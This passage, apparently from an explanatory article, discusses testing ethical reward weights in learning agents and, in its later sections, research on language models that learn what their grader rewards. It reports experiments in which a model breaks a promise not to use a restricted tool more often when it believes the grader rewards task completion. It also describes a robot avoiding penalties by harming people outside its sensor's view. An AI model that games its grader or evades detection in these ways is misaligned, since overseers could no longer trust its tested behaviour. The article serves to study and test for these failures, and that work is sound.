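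Even if a complete count finds no breaches in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. It also helps to measure something the reward leaves out. In the apple game, donated apples were going to waste, which could be seen from a count of the apples in the box but not from the ethical reward.

### Change the environment until the ranking breaks

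The three boxes in the apple game needed weights of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9. A designer who computed the weight for the largest box and then used it with the middle box would probably find the weight too small. The required weight rises and then falls as the box gets bigger, so testing only the smallest and largest boxes would not have revealed the problem.

The most useful changes give the agent more to gain from a breach. For the delivery robot, a tester might raise the bonus for speed, crowd the pavement, or add other robots that don't yield. The tester should increase each change step by step until the robot starts to give up a higher-ranked value for a lower-ranked one, and can then compare the conditions at that point with those the robot will face.

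If the robot fails in new conditions, retraining it there with the same reward helps find the cause. If the retrained robot behaves well, the weights are probably large enough and the original training was too narrow. If it still fails, the weights may be too small. *Safety embedding* describes a planned test of this kind, in which a car trains on one road with weights computed for another.

### Check the margin

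The ethical policy should score higher than the next-best policy by more than the learner's likely error. In the crowded street, queueing scores only 0.3 more than squeezing past, so errors of 0.2 in opposite directions could make the robot choose wrongly. Doubling the safety weight alone wouldn't help, because squeezing past would still score 3.7. If the designer also doubles the comfort weight, squeezing past scores 0.4 and driving in the road scores −2.6, which raises the margin to 3.6.

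In a large environment, the designer can't list every rival, but can produce some by training agents with smaller ethical weights and scoring them with the final weight. Mayoral Macau and colleagues report returns that make this possible for the efficient agent in the three-agent game, where the weight is 2.8.

| Policy | Own goal | Ethical return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −43.62 | 0 | −43.62 |
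| Reference | −98.18 | 19.61 | −43.27 |
| Learned with the final weight | −100.78 | 18.78 | −48.20 |

The reference policy beats the selfish one by only 0.35, and the policy the agent learned scores lower than both. This doesn't prove that the weight is too small, because the selfish agent earned its returns among other selfish agents. A better test would keep the other agents on their ethical policies, retrain one agent from scratch on the combined reward, and check whether it finds a policy that earns more reward than donating. Until someone runs that test, the perfect survival rate shows only that one learner reached good behaviour, and another might not.

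### Look at individual episodes

Suppose one delivery robot bumps into one person every round, while another bumps into no one for nine rounds and then ten people on the tenth. Both average one bump per round. The Barcelona and Vienna methods compare expected returns, which are averages, so their guarantees don't distinguish between the two robots.

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of training agents to avoid violations in Craftax. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and in some versions ends the game after one or several. Another uses a weighted sum and tries five different weights. A third adjusts the penalty during training until the average number of violations stays within a limit. The fourth sets a budget for each game and scores the game as

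g(v) × R − c × v

where R is the game's total reward, v is the number of violations, and c is a small charge for each. The factor g(v) is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once it exceeds it. With a budget of one and a charge of 1, a game with a total reward of 34 is worth about 33 after one violation and about −2 after two. The agent maximises the average of these scores, so a good game can't make another game's excess harmless. It also observes its running totals, since whether it can afford another violation depends on what it has already done.

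In the main test, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counts as a violation. Agents can get food easily by killing, or they can farm instead. Agents without restrictions killed at least one creature in 95% of games. When Singh and colleagues plotted average reward against average violations, all four methods fell on roughly the same curve. Differences appeared when they looked at individual games, about 2,400 for each kind of agent.

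| Training | Average reward | Violations per 1,000 steps | Games with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each game | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjusted penalty | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted-sum agent because it earned slightly more reward. But it also committed nearly twice as many violations overall, so one would expect its worst games to be worse. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and they differ little. The difference was much larger in a second test, where cutting more than eight units of wood was a violation. At similar rewards, the agent with a budget committed more than one violation in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agent with an adjusted penalty. Both results come from one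 game and three random seeds, and one training run in the second test collapsed.

When Singh and colleagues raised the budget from one killing to two and then four, the average number of killings in the worst tenth of games rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10, but the agents earned no more reward.

They argue for judging each episode separately because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. That is true, but it doesn't make ten bumps on one round worse than one bump on each of ten rounds, since the same number of people get hurt. The designer needs a further reason to judge episodes separately, such as a duty that applies to every round or damage that grows when several breaches happen in the same round. If only the total number of injuries matters, the average is the right measure. Individual episodes are still worth reading, because the worst ones may share a cause that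 the designer can fix, such as rain on a sensor.

### Agents that learn what the grader rewards

All these tests rely on a sensor, an automaton or a person to detect breaches. If the robot's bump sensor covers only its front, the robot could brush past people with its side without receiving a penalty or having a breach recorded. It could even be following the ethical policy under the Barcelona theorem, which defines that policy by the rewards. Raising the weight doesn't help, because it increases the benefit of avoiding detection in the same proportion. The designer needs a second source of evidence that isn't used in training, such as street cameras.

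The delivery robot learns only which actions bring reward, but a language model can also learn about the process that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

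Their method changes the model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in computer code and users prefer another. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then write code, and the measure is

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when users prefer A

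If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that consistently follows its users has a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. To check the method, they trained one model to favour users, one to favour the grader and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model favoured.

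*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies contrastive belief updates to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it. One copy of the model gets documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy gets documents stating the opposite. The paper reports how often the model broke its promise.

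| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's 9% and 87% show that whether it ranked honesty above its task depended on its beliefs about the grader. A tester who saw only the 9% might conclude that it ranks honesty first regardless. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training across a set of coding tests, though by varying amounts. Training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on its tests had a similar effect, raising the gap from 33 to 86 points.

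The o3 versions had no safety training, so these rates don't describe the product that people used. But there are signs of the same tendency in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model acts on what it believes the grader wants.

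Adding more training situations, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts the grader in the new situations also earns full reward there. Punishing bad behaviour may likewise teach the model only what the grader punishes.

### From grid worlds to language models

The Barcelona and Vienna experiments used agents in grids, simple games and simulated traffic. None used a language model, so they provide no direct evidence that ranked rewards would work for one. The exact method can't apply because a language model's state includes all the text it has read so far, so there are far too many states to list. The approximate method could apply in principle, but each step of its search for a weight requires a complete training run.

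Some of the method could still be useful. Developers often train language models on feedback from people or other models, with aims such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They could score these aims separately, rank them, and use the scores of trained models to estimate a weight. Suppose one version of a model scores 0.95 on honesty and 0.70 on finishing tasks, and another scores 0.80 and 0.90. The more honest version wins if the weight w on honesty satisfies

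0.95w + 0.70 > 0.80w + 0.90

so w must exceed about 1.33. This compares only two versions, and further training could produce a third that requires a larger weight. It also assumes that the honesty score measures honesty.

The broken-promise test suggests that this assumption may be the harder problem. If the grader always put honesty first, a reward-seeking model would keep its promises during training and pass the tests for separate objectives, margins and individual episodes. Those tests can't show what it would do when it believed nobody was grading it. Tests in small grid worlds can't show this either, because their agents have no beliefs about a grader.

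A hard limit outside the model doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In the promise test, the developer could block the restricted tool, and the model could not use it whatever it predicted about the grader. This works for actions that a program can recognise, such as opening a file or sending a payment, but not for false statements, which look like any other text until someone checks whether they are true.
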